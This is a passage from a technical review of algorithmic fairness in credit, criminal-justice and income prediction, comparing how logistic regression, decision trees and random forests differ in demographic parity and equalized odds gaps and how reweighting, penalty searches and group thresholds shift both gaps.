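The models differ partly because of the threshold for predicting a positive outcome, which Cooper and colleagues set at an estimated probability of 0.5. Logistic regression rarely estimates a probability that high when positives are uncommon. In the Taiwan Credit data, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, but logistic regression predicted default for only 7% of women and 8% of men. The decision tree predicted it for 23% and 25%. Logistic regression's gaps are small partly because it predicts so few defaults, and it misses three-quarters of the people who do default.

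On both data sets, the models rank in the opposite order when the gap in prediction rates is measured as a ratio instead of a difference, so logistic regression has the largest gap instead of the smallest. On Taiwan Credit, it predicts default 1.22 times as often for men as for women, compared with 1.17 times for the forest and 1.09 for the tree. On Adult, it predicts a high income 3.2 times as often for men, compared with 3.0 times for the forest and 2.7 for the tree.

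*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives a more extreme example from the online lender Lending Club. A gradient boosting model, the type that includes XGBoost, predicted that fewer than 4% of borrowers would default, when 20% did. Its demographic parity gap between income groups was only 2.4 percentage points, but it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter, although their actual default rate was 1.4 times as high.

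A better comparison would set each model's threshold so that all the models predicted a positive outcome for the same share of cases. Cooper and colleagues' tables cannot show how the models would then rank, because all the results in them use a threshold of 0.5.

Noise is a second possible explanation for the tree's smaller gaps, and the tables allow a rough test. If some of a model's decisions are effectively random, its informativeness and all its gaps shrink in the same proportion. The tree fits this pattern fairly well on COMPAS, where it has 69% of logistic regression's informativeness, 70% of its demographic parity gap, 63% of its TPR gap and 79% of its FPR gap. It doesn't fit on the New York mortgages, where the tree has 98% of the informativeness but only 54% of the demographic parity gap and 23% of the FPR gap.

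Results from super ensembling, which removes much of the noise, suggest that noise accounts for part of the New York difference. Super ensembling raised the tree's FPR gap between white and non-white applicants from 3.7 to 8.4 points, still only about half the 15.7-point gap for logistic regression after the same treatment. The comparison is approximate because the tree ensemble made no prediction for about one applicant in eight.

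A third possibility is that trees and forests recover the protected attribute from other columns. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, provide some evidence for this. They included the protected attribute in the models' inputs, then scored each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averaged the two scores. Averaging cancels the attribute's direct effect but leaves any effect of its proxies. On Adult, it reduced logistic regression's demographic parity gap from 18.7 to 11.6 points, but the forest's only from 19.3 to 18.4. Over a third of logistic regression's gap came directly from the column for sex, while nearly all of the forest's came from other features. The contrast was weaker on COMPAS, where the gap fell by 7 points for logistic regression and 5 for the forest.

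A model's ability to predict group membership does not necessarily change the gaps, however. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) compared a logistic regression with a random forest and boosted trees for predicting defaults on consumer credit. The more flexible methods were better at predicting whether a borrower belonged to a minority or had a low income. But the precision of the default predictions differed between groups by about the same amount for every kind of model, even when the researchers trained a separate model for each group.

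*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* includes an unplanned test of removing race, because its Law School results come from two versions of the code, only one of which kept race as an input. Logistic regression's demographic parity gap was 32.9 points in both versions, and gradient boosting's was 35.1 points with race and 34.2 without. The gaps remain either because other columns reveal race or because the groups differ in the grades and test scores that predict passing the bar exam, and this test can't show which.

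The linear form of logistic regression may explain its unusual result on California income. Cooper and colleagues list 404 features for COMPAS and 97 for Adult, which suggests that each category has its own column there, but only eight for California income. Occupation, one of the eight, is therefore probably a single code number. Logistic regression can give that number only one weight, which treats a higher code as always meaning more income or always meaning less. A tree can pick out ranges of codes, including well-paid occupations in which most workers are men. This would explain why the tree's predictions in the table favour men more than logistic regression's do, but not why logistic regression has the larger gaps by race. A researcher could test the idea by giving each occupation its own column and retraining the models.

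All three models may also over-predict employment for women because sex is not one of their inputs. If women are less likely to have a job than men of the same age and education, a model that makes the same predictions for both will wrongly class more women without jobs as employed. The false positive gap of at least 8 points for every kind of model fits this explanation, but Cooper and colleagues did not test it by training a version that included sex.

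Finally, any comparison between kinds of model also depends on the settings chosen for each. Cooper and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed, and a tree with a smaller maximum depth would be less noisy and might have different gaps. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) trained many versions of five methods, including all three discussed here, with different settings and sets of features, and kept only those in the top 5% for accuracy in each search. That left a developer between 250 and 464 models to choose from per data set. According to the paper, choosing among such models by accuracy alone rarely produces one that also does well on fairness. If a study compares one forest with one logistic regression, each tuned for accuracy, a difference in their gaps could therefore come from the settings rather than the kind of model.

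### Other comparisons of uncorrected models

No ranking of the three kinds of model holds across data sets. The table gives results from Arévalo and Oliva and from *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Neither study tested single decision trees. The first figure in each pair is the demographic parity gap in points. The second is the gap in error rates, which Arévalo and Oliva report as the average of the TPR and FPR gaps and the other study reports as the larger of the two.

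| Data set and groups | Study | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Arévalo and Oliva | 18.7 / 9.6 | 19.3 / 8.5 | 18.5 / 7.3 |
| COMPAS, race | Arévalo and Oliva | 23.6 / 20.3 | 18.3 / 14.9 | 18.2 / 15.0 |
| German Credit, age | Arévalo and Oliva | 10.7 / 9.6 | 6.0 / 4.4 | 7.0 / 5.3 |
| MEPS, race | *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* | 6.9 / 3.4 | 8.9 / 5.3 | 9.2 / 5.6 |
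| Law School, race | *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* | 32.9 / 54.3 | 33.6 / 52.4 | 34.2 / 51.8 |
| Student maths grades, sex | *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* | 21.2 / 20.4 | 23.5 / 26.3 | 23.7 / 31.4 |

Random forests have smaller gaps than logistic regression on COMPAS and German Credit, and larger ones on MEPS and the student grades. On Adult, the two models' demographic parity gaps are within a point of each other. The student result is weak evidence because the data cover only 395 pupils, so a test set of one fifth would have only about 80.

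The results are most consistent on COMPAS, where Arévalo and Oliva, like Cooper and colleagues, found a smaller demographic parity gap and more equal error rates with forests than with logistic regression. Arévalo and Oliva's forest was almost as accurate as their logistic regression (66.2% compared with 66.6%), so the difference in fairness is harder to attribute to noise. Their gaps are larger than Cooper and colleagues' for both models, perhaps because their inputs included race.

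Very small groups can reverse even this result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* split the COMPAS defendants into six racial groups and measured the largest difference between any two. Its test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Logistic regression had a slightly smaller demographic parity gap than the random forest with everyone included (54.5 points against 56.8), but a much larger one without those eight people (38.5 against 20.2). Removing them also reduced the equalized odds gap for gradient boosting from 100 points to 29.6.

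On German Credit, Arévalo and Oliva's confidence intervals for the forest and logistic regression do not overlap. However, the widths of the intervals imply about 100 repeated evaluations, all drawn from the same 1,000 borrowers. The intervals therefore show how precisely the researchers measured the average gap for this data set, and are much weaker evidence of how the models would compare on other borrowers. The gaps also varied between evaluations, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points.

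Results on mortgage data also conflict. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compared four classifiers on HMDA data. Logistic regression had the smallest differences in prediction rates and false positive rates, whereas Cooper and colleagues found its gaps to be the largest between racial groups in New York. The random forest's prediction rates were the closest to equal when compared as a ratio, but not when compared as a difference. Logistic regression on Taiwan Credit showed the same reversal, so the cause may again be a model that seldom predicts a rare outcome. The paper concludes that the conventional measures do not settle which model is fairest. Its test, based on how errors are spread across the groups, rejected fairness for all four classifiers, and it attributes the unfairness to the data rather than the choice of model.

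Two studies that cover more conditions give slight evidence that logistic regression is less fair. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) trained several kinds of model on datasets with missing values, including Adult and COMPAS. Random forests were the fairest on average and logistic regression the least fair, and the kind of model had a statistically significant effect in most cases. On Adult and COMPAS, the fairer combinations of model and repair method were often also the more accurate ones. Missing values may affect the models differently, though, so the ranking may not hold for complete data.

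*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares its own model with logistic regression and XGBoost over 12 tasks, which allows an indirect comparison between those two. One version of its model had an equalized odds gap 74.7% smaller than XGBoost's and 78.3% smaller than logistic regression's. If these percentages compare average gaps, logistic regression's equalized odds gap was about 16% larger than XGBoost's. By the same calculation, its demographic parity gap was about 1% smaller, so the choice between the two affected gaps in error rates much more than gaps in prediction rates.

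In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026), a random forest had larger demographic parity gaps than any of the language models tested on the same task. The forest and a language model trained on the same table both had an average TPR gap of 7.1 points. Adding summaries of written case notes reduced the language model's gap to 2.1 points and made the model more accurate, so in this case the extra information reduced the TPR gap more than changing the model did.

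## What happens to one gap when a correction targets the other

Most corrections target one fairness standard, but they nearly always change both gaps. The gaps tend to shrink together when the group with the higher base rate also starts with higher true and false positive rates, as in COMPAS. If a model already nearly meets one standard, correcting it for the other usually widens the gap that was small. The choice of method matters less, because the common methods have much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group.

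### Reweighting the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed changing how much each training case counts. Their method, reweighing, removes the statistical link between group and outcome before training starts. Every case in group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

This is the share of cases that would have that group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) proposed a variant that divides the size of the group by the number of its cases with that outcome. The table shows both for the lender's two groups of 100 applicants.

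| | Cases | Reweighing weight | Weighted cases | FairBalance weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 50 | 0.70 | 35 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Group A, would default | 50 | 1.30 | 65 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Group B, would repay | 20 | 1.75 | 35 | 5.00 | 100 |
| Group B, would default | 80 | 0.81 | 65 | 1.25 | 100 |

Reweighing gives both groups a base rate of 35%, and FairBalance gives both a base rate of 50%.

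Kamiran and Calders developed reweighing for demographic parity, but it works better as a correction for equalized odds. It gives all cases with the same group and outcome the same weight, so weighting doesn't change a group's TPR or FPR, but it does change the group's approval rate. For example, a model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups approves 41% of each group in the weighted data, where equal base rates mean that equalized odds also produces demographic parity. In the original data, where the base rates differ, the same model approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B.

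Yu and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce equalized odds only if the weighted base rates are equal. They assume that the model's errors average out to zero within each group, as they do for a logistic regression with a separate input for each group. Let π be a group's weighted base rate, c₁ the average score of its positive cases and c₀ the average score of its negative cases. The average score in the group then equals π, so

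πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀ = π, and therefore π / (1 − π) = c₀ / (1 − c₁).

If c₁ and c₀ are the same in every group, π must also be the same. When π is one half, c₁ + c₀ = 1 in every group, so any difference between groups in c₁ comes with an equal and opposite difference in c₀. The proof concerns average scores, so gaps can remain once a threshold turns the scores into decisions.

The same equation shows why uncorrected models often favour one group on both measures. A group with a higher base rate must have a higher c₀, a higher c₁ or both. According to Yu and colleagues, a model trained on the COMPAS data has a higher FPR and a lower FNR for Black defendants because more of them reoffended in the data.

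The test of the weights used logistic regression and compared four groups defined by sex and race. The table gives medians over 30 random splits. Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points.

| Data set | Correction | Accuracy | TPR gap | Average of TPR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 67% | 23 | 31 |
| | Reweighing | 67% | 11 | 7 |
| | FairBalance | 66% | 7 | 5 |
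| Adult | None | 85% | 19 | 14 |
| | Reweighing | 84% | 17 | 8 |
| | FairBalance | 81% | 8 | 3 |

The base rates in COMPAS are not far from 50%, so the average of the TPR and FPR gaps is close to the error-rate part of the demographic parity gap. The fall in that average from 31 points to 7 therefore implies that the groups' prediction rates also moved much closer together, with almost no loss of accuracy. The same inference does not work for Adult, where high incomes are rare and the FPR gap therefore has far more weight in the demographic parity gap than the TPR gap.

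Trees and forests can use the weights too, by weighting cases when they choose splits and label leaves. The effect on a fully grown tree is limited because a leaf whose training cases all have the same outcome keeps its label whatever their weights. The weights can change only which splits the tree makes.

### A learner against a set of penalties

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find the weights by repeated training instead of by formula. Their method works with any kind of model that accepts weighted cases:

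1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Compare each group's rates with those of the whole population. Demographic parity uses the prediction rate, and equalized odds uses the TPR and FPR.
3. Increase the penalty for positive predictions in groups whose rate is too high, and reduce it in groups whose rate is too low.
4. Retrain with the new penalties and return to step 2.
5. Stop when neither a different model nor different penalties would change the result by more than a chosen amount.

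The final classifier makes each decision with one of the trained models, picked at random. Agarwal and colleagues describe the training procedure as a game between two players. One picks models to minimize the sum of the error and the fairness penalties, and the other sets the penalties to maximize it. The average of their choices approaches an equilibrium, where the classifier is the most accurate randomized one that satisfies the constraint on the training data.

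A demographic parity correction adds the same penalty, δ, to every approval in a group, while an equalized odds penalty can also differ between people who would repay and people who would default. If a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss, then with the demographic parity penalty, approving someone who would repay adds δ and refusing them adds 1, so the case has a weight of 1 − δ. For someone who would default, the weight is 1 + δ.

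The reweighing weights in the lender's example correspond to penalties of 0.30 for everyone in group A, −0.75 for people in group B who would repay, and −0.19 for people in group B who would default. Because group B needs two different values, a search for demographic parity could not produce these weights, but a search for equalized odds could. Agarwal and colleagues note more generally, in a footnote, that reweighting was developed for demographic parity but matches weights available in their equalized odds search.

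Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted trees on the Adult, COMPAS, Law School and Dutch census datasets. Most corrections removed much of the targeted gap with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data. Reweighting reduced the gap efficiently relative to the accuracy lost, but it often left a substantial gap. Each run targeted one fairness standard, and they list the trade-off between accuracy and several standards as an open problem.

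A fully grown tree that classifies its training data perfectly has no equalized odds gap on that data, so penalties on that gap stay at zero even if the tree has a large gap on new cases. A developer has to limit the tree's depth first or measure the gaps on separate data.

### Thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues' method does not change the trained model and gives each group its own threshold. Separate thresholds are enough for demographic parity, but equalized odds usually also requires making some decisions at random, because the groups' ROC curves differ.

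Weights and penalties have nearly the same effect as thresholds if the model knows each person's group and estimates probabilities well. Suppose an applicant repays with probability s, and the training data give weight w₁ to people who repay and w₀ to people who default. The retrained model approves the applicant when w₁s exceeds w₀(1 − s), which means when

s > w₀ / (w₀ + w₁).

The reweighing weights raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 in group A and lower it to 0.32 in group B. A demographic parity penalty of δ moves a group's threshold to (1 + δ)/2. Each correction raises both TPR and FPR in one group and lowers both in the other, so it changes both gaps.

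Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that setting separate thresholds for each group does as well in practice as more elaborate methods. They trained 1,000 models on each of five Folktables tasks, using logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, with and without corrections from five other methods. On each task they took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and used validation data to set thresholds for four racial groups, at every level of tolerance for an equalized odds gap. The result matched or beat all 1,000 models on accuracy and the equalized odds gap.

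Earlier comparisons often favoured newer methods because those methods started from a better model or were allowed larger fairness gaps. Cruz and Hardt removed the advantage of a better starting model by "unprocessing" each corrected model, which means choosing the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy without a fairness constraint. Other researchers have also found the published comparisons inconsistent. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments to compare corrections made during training under common conditions.

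Tang and Zhang proved that, for equalized odds, correcting a model during training can always do at least as well as post-processing, because it can use every feature while post-processing has only the model's output. Cruz and Hardt explain their result by saying that scores on tabular data are probably already close to the best possible, which leaves little to gain from correcting during training. With thresholds, however, the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, while Agarwal and colleagues' method needs that information only during training.

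### Corrections inside the tree

Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, changed how a tree chooses its splits. An ordinary tree picks the split with the largest gain, meaning the one that best separates the outcomes. Theirs subtracts the gain in separating the protected groups:

fair gain = gain for the outcome − gain for the protected attribute.

A split scores zero if it separates men from women as well as it separates high earners from low earners. A forest of trees built with this scoring rule had no gap between men's and women's average predictions on the Adult dataset, compared with 30.4 points for an ordinary forest. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%.

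About three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the fair forest. On German Credit, the fair forest's accuracy was 70.0%, the same as the share of good credits in the data. In both cases, people with similar features also always got the same prediction. The forests had probably stopped distinguishing between people, which is the only way to satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity exactly if base rates differ between groups.

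Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2020) instead repair a trained model in *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*. Their tool lists every path from the top of a tree to a leaf and divides each path by group. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then flips the decisions on some paths until every group's prediction rate is at least, say, 80% of every other group's. If flipping whole paths is not enough, the tool splits them further.

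The solver searches for a repair that changes few decisions. It does not account for whether the people affected would repay, so it can close a demographic parity gap by approving defaulters in one group and refusing reliable borrowers in another. The equalized odds gap may grow or shrink as a result.

### Eight evaluations of group thresholds

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, counting the two versions of the Law School data separately. Besides the data sets already described, the evaluations used data on farm loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, compared by type of business. The study corrected each model for demographic parity and, separately, for equalized odds. Among the thresholds that met the constraint, it chose those with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average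 of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly.

The table shows the gap each correction targeted in logistic regression and random forests, in percentage points (before → after).

| Evaluation | Logistic regression, demographic parity | Logistic regression, equalized odds | Random forest, demographic parity | Random forest, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 54.5 → 71.4 | 70.1 → 65.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 |
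| Folktables income | 30.1 → 34.8 | 72.8 → 31.4 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 73.2 → 83.6 |
| Law School, with race | 32.9 → 1.1 | 54.3 → 6.0 | – | – |
| Law School, without race | 32.9 → 1.0 | 54.3 → 6.1 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 52.4 → 47.2 |
| Lending Club | 1.8 → 1.9 | 3.8 → 4.7 | – | – |
| Farm loans | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.5 → 4.7 | – | – |
| MEPS | 6.9 → 1.3 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 5.3 → 7.1 |
| Student maths grades | 21.2 → 1.0 | 20.4 → 18.8 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 26.3 → 18.0 |

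The table does not give both gaps for any corrected model. On Law School, for example, the demographic parity gap of 1.1 points and the equalized odds gap of 6.0 points come from two different sets of thresholds, so they do not show that a single model nearly meets both standards.

The clearest success was on Law School, where boosted trees did about as well as logistic regression. The demographic parity gap for boosted trees fell from 35.1 to 3.0 points, and their equalized odds gap fell from 52.8 to 0.7. In the version without race, the demographic parity correction lowered accuracy by 14.8 points for logistic regression and 15.9 for boosted trees, but by only 1.0 for the forest.

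Part of that drop in accuracy comes from the change of goal. The original models used the default threshold, while the corrected ones were optimized for balanced accuracy, which gives the 11% of students who failed the bar exam as much weight as the 89% who passed. The corrected forest may have lost little accuracy simply because it predicts very few failures. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be 89% accurate and have no gap.

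The correction tended to widen the demographic parity gap when that gap was already small. With boosted trees included, the correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. On the farm loans, the boosted trees' demographic parity gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points and their equalized odds gap from 7.3 to 17.7.

The uncorrected model for farm loans had small gaps largely because it predicted default for only about 2% of borrowers. After the demographic parity correction, it predicted default for 16% to 19%, depending on the type of business, although only 5% defaulted. Predicting default more often makes larger gaps possible. The study did not test thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy alone, so it does not show how much of the change came from optimizing balanced accuracy and how much came from the fairness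 constraint.

### Why forests need held-out data

The demographic parity correction made the random forest's gap much worse on MEPS and the student grades, though it almost closed the gap for logistic regression. The thresholds were chosen on the same records used to train the models, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. Its training accuracy was 100% on the student grades and 99.6% on MEPS.

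Suppose a forest gives scores above 0.7 to all the training pupils who passed and scores below 0.3 to all those who failed. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 reproduces the groups' base rates exactly. To equalize the prediction rates, the method has to move at least one group's threshold above 0.7 or below 0.3. The scores of new pupils are much less extreme, so a threshold of 0.8 might fail almost everyone in that group, and one of 0.2 might pass almost everyone.

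When the study held out a quarter of the training records and chose thresholds on them, the forest's demographic parity gap fell from 23.5 to 0.7 points on the student data and from 8.6 to 3.7 points on MEPS. Thresholds chosen on the records used for training had raised the gap to 36.3 and 25.3 points. The 0.7 is partly luck, because the test set is so small that a single changed prediction moves a group's rate by more than two points. For logistic regression and boosted trees, which fit the training records less closely, held-out thresholds reduced the gap by less than thresholds chosen on the training records.

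The forest's close fit to its training data may also explain its poor results on equalized odds. A model that makes almost no errors on its training records seems to meet equalized odds there already, so the method has little to correct. On Law School without race, the forest's equalized odds gap fell by only a tenth, whereas logistic regression's fell by almost nine-tenths. Cruz and Hardt, whose models included forests, avoided this problem by choosing thresholds on validation data.

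A smaller difficulty is that Fairlearn's method sometimes picks between two thresholds at random, so otherwise identical runs in the study gave different results. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable. In a real lending system, two applicants from the same group with identical scores could still get different decisions.

### How very small groups distort the results

On COMPAS, the demographic parity correction appeared to widen the gap to 71.4 points for both logistic regression and the random forest. That figure is five-sevenths, which suggests it comes from the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the test set. If a model rates five of the seven Asian defendants as high risk and the Native American defendant as low risk, the largest gap between any two groups is at least 71.4 points, regardless of how the model rates the other 1,227 people.

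The table repeats the comparison using only groups with at least 30 people in the test set. It shows the demographic parity gap before and after the demographic parity correction.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 38.5 → 18.7 | 20.2 → 16.3 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Folktables income | 30.1 → 11.4 | 27.6 → 17.7 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

The correction now reduces the gap for all six models. Across the whole study, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrink, up from 9. The exception is the student forest, whose gap also shrinks when the thresholds are set on held-out data. The remaining gaps on COMPAS are 16 to 20 points, well above the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable.

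### Measurements of both gaps

Far fewer experiments report both gaps after a correction than report only the targeted one. The table combines Jiang and Dobriban's neural network results with results for trees and forests. Arrows again show before → after, and gaps are in points unless marked otherwise.

| Study and model | Data set | Target | Demographic parity gap | Gap in error rates | Accuracy |
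|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Dobriban, neural network | COMPAS | Demographic parity | 28 → 6 or less | 27 → 6 or less | 68% → 67% |
| Jiang and Dobriban, neural network | COMPAS | Four standards | 28 → 5 | 27 → 5 | 68% → 61% |
| Jiang and Dobriban, neural network | Folktables income | Four standards | 25 → 5 | 24 → 5 | 79% → 69% |
| Raff and colleagues, random forest | Adult | Similar predictions for both sexes | 30.4 → 0 | 0 after, if everyone gets the same prediction | 85.0% → 75.3% |
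| *Talking Trees*, standard decision tree | Adult | Each gap separately | 31.8 → 9.6 | 13.2 → 0.2 (TPR only) | AUC 0.83 → 0.72–0.74 |
| *Talking Trees*, tree built by a language model | School performance | Gender neutrality | 9.9% → 6.9% (relative) | FPR 51.7% → 20.0%, TPR 5.2% → 4.4% (relative) | 83.1% → 85.5% |

The last two rows come from Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues' *Talking Trees* (2025). For the standard tree on Adult, they searched 1,000 combinations of settings, such as maximum depth and minimum leaf size, on each of five splits of the data. They ran separate searches for the highest AUC, the smallest demographic parity gap and the smallest TPR gap. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the searches were separate, the two small gaps may come from different trees, so the standard tree's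 row is weaker evidence than Jiang and Dobriban's.

The searches for small gaps had to keep AUC above 0.70. Without that limit, every search ended with a tree that predicted a low income for everyone, with both gaps at zero and an AUC of 0.5. The fair forest also seems to have ended up predicting a low income for everyone.

GPT-5 built the tree in the last row in small steps, using editing tools. The researchers asked for a tree that was as gender-neutral as possible, even if it performed worse. Given the same instruction on Adult, the model removed columns such as relationship and marital status, gave women's records more weight and tried raising the scores of leaves that contained mostly women. Both gaps fell there too, and were smaller than those of the standard tree with the highest AUC.

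The relative figures for school performance give the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate, as a percentage of the overall rate. Accuracy rose because the training labels came from biased human judgements while the test labels recorded actual results, so making the model less biased also brought its predictions closer to those results. But when the researchers also compared pupils by their parents' education, which the instruction did not mention, they found that the correction had raised the largest deviation in prediction rates from 9.9% to 20.4% and in FPR from 51.7% to 60.0%.

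*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports how a correction for equalized odds affected both gaps in boosted trees on Folktables income data. The rate of high-income predictions rose from 72% to 83% of the white rate for Black respondents, and from 70% to 92% for multiracial respondents. The equalized odds gap fell from 76.7 to 41.7 points, although very small groups distort both figures. The ratios may have improved partly because the new thresholds predicted high incomes for more people in every group, so this result is only weak evidence that both gaps can be reduced together.

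These measurements all show that both gaps can fall, but most of the models in the table with predictive power are neural networks. For logistic regression, the closest evidence is the reweighing experiment on COMPAS, where the fall in the demographic parity gap is inferred. The only random forest in the table probably gives everyone the same prediction.

### What the formula predicts for the three models

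The formula for the demographic parity gap can supply some of the missing information. If a developer closes either gap and average informativeness stays the same, the other gap will be at least as large as the base-rate part of the formula.

The table applies this to Cooper and colleagues' average models. The figures are in points, listed in the order logistic regression / decision tree / random forest, and do not show which group each gap favours.

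| Data set and groups | Demographic parity gap before | Equalized odds gap before | Least left in one gap after closing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 14.5 / 10.1 / 13.0 | 15.8 / 9.9 / 12.4 | 3.0 / 2.1 / 2.5 |
| New York mortgages, race | 11.5 / 6.2 / 7.9 | 15.8 / 3.7 / 5.9 | 3.7 / 3.5 / 4.0 |
| California income, race | 9.2 / 7.0 / 8.4 | 6.3 / 3.1 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.1 / 4.6 |
| Adult, sex | 18.3 / 20.3 / 20.0 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 10.0 | 10.2 / 9.7 / 10.0 |
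| California income, sex | 2.7 / 7.5 / 7.4 | 4.1 / 2.0 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 5.6 / 6.4 |
| California employment, sex | 4.3 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 11.2 / 8.1 / 8.2 | 3.8 / 3.9 / 4.0 |

On COMPAS, correcting for either equalized odds or demographic parity could remove most of both gaps with any of the three models. This is consistent with Jiang and Dobriban's result for demographic parity alone. The same pattern holds for logistic regression on the New York mortgage data, but the decision tree's equalized odds gap there is already so small that correcting for demographic parity could hardly reduce it.

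The choice of target matters much more on Adult. Closing the equalized odds gap would roughly halve the demographic parity gap for all three models. Closing the demographic parity gap instead would leave an equalized odds gap of about 10 points or more, roughly the same size as before but now favouring women.

For income predictions in California, with gaps measured between men and women, closing the equalized odds gap would slightly shrink the demographic parity gap for the decision tree and the random forest. It would more than double the demographic parity gap for logistic regression, whose errors had been offsetting the difference in base rates. Closing the demographic parity gap would widen the equalized odds gap for all three models, with the largest increase for the forest, from 1.2 points to at least 6.4.

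For employment, the tree and the forest begin with almost equal prediction rates for men and women, but closing their equalized odds gap would open a demographic parity gap of about 4 points. For logistic regression, the demographic parity gap would stay close to 4 points but switch from favouring women to favouring men.

These predictions assume that the correction leaves the model as informative as before. A correction that makes many decisions at random, as equalized odds may require for a fully grown tree, would leave smaller gaps than the table shows but cause more errors. Thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy can have the opposite effect on a model that rarely predicts the positive class, because they often make its decisions more informative, which increases the base-rate part of the gap.

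## Which gap should give way when both cannot be closed

People who accept that the two gaps cannot both be closed still disagree about which standard to relax, partly because they disagree about the data. Equalized odds compares decisions with recorded outcomes, so mistakes in the records can distort it. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, which helps if the records are biased but does harm if they are sound. Some critics reject both standards and would apply the same risk threshold to everyone.

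### Outcomes that are biased or missing

An auditor can check demographic parity using only the decisions and each person's group. Bargh and colleagues see this as an advantage because reliable outcomes are often scarce. They accept loan repayment as a realistic record of what happened, but urge caution with past hiring decisions, which may contain discrimination. The HMDA mortgage data have the same weakness, since their "true" outcome is the lender's own decision. Comparing approval rates would at least show that the groups fared differently.

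Even repayment records cover only the applicants who received a loan, a problem researchers call selective labelling. If a lender turned away 100 people in one group who would have repaid, those 100 are not counted in its TPR, and a model trained on its records may keep refusing people like them.

Biased records can completely hide unequal treatment from a measure of equalized odds. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 320 of them in the first group and only 200 in the second. A model flags 70% of the people whom police later arrest and 20% of everyone else, so its equalized odds gap for re-arrest is zero. But among people who actually reoffend, it flags 60% in the first group and 45% in the second. The demographic parity gap is a sign of this problem, because the model flags 360 people in the first group and 300 in the second, a difference of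 6 percentage points.

Equal prediction rates make sense in this example because the two groups reoffend equally often. If the true rates differed, demographic parity would introduce an error of its own, and an auditor can't tell from arrest records alone whether they do. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see no easy solution, but note that practitioners often switch to an outcome less open to bias, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor drug offences.

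Biased outcomes also weaken the objection that fairness corrections reduce accuracy. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy is always measured against an outcome somebody chose. A hiring model may predict how closely candidates resemble current employees, while the employer wants to know who would do the job well. A correction could then lower the measured accuracy but still improve hiring. The school-performance experiment with language-model trees is an example, because accuracy rose once the test labels recorded actual results.

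If the records are sound, the case for equalized odds is stronger. A perfect model satisfies it, so better predictions need not conflict with it. It also concerns the people with the clearest complaint, such as creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses. Demographic parity gives them little protection. A lender that approved 40% of each group, choosing carefully in group A and by lottery in group B, would satisfy demographic parity while refusing 60% of the creditworthy people in group B.

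### The same risk, different treatment

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to both standards. They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This usually leaves both gaps open, because a group's rates depend on how risk is distributed within it.

In the table's invented example, a court detains defendants whose chance of re-arrest is at least 50%, and the risk estimates are correct for everyone.

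| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 70% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 45% | 30% |
| Detention rate | 50% | 20% |
| TPR | 77.8% | 46.7% |
| FPR | 27.3% | 8.6% |

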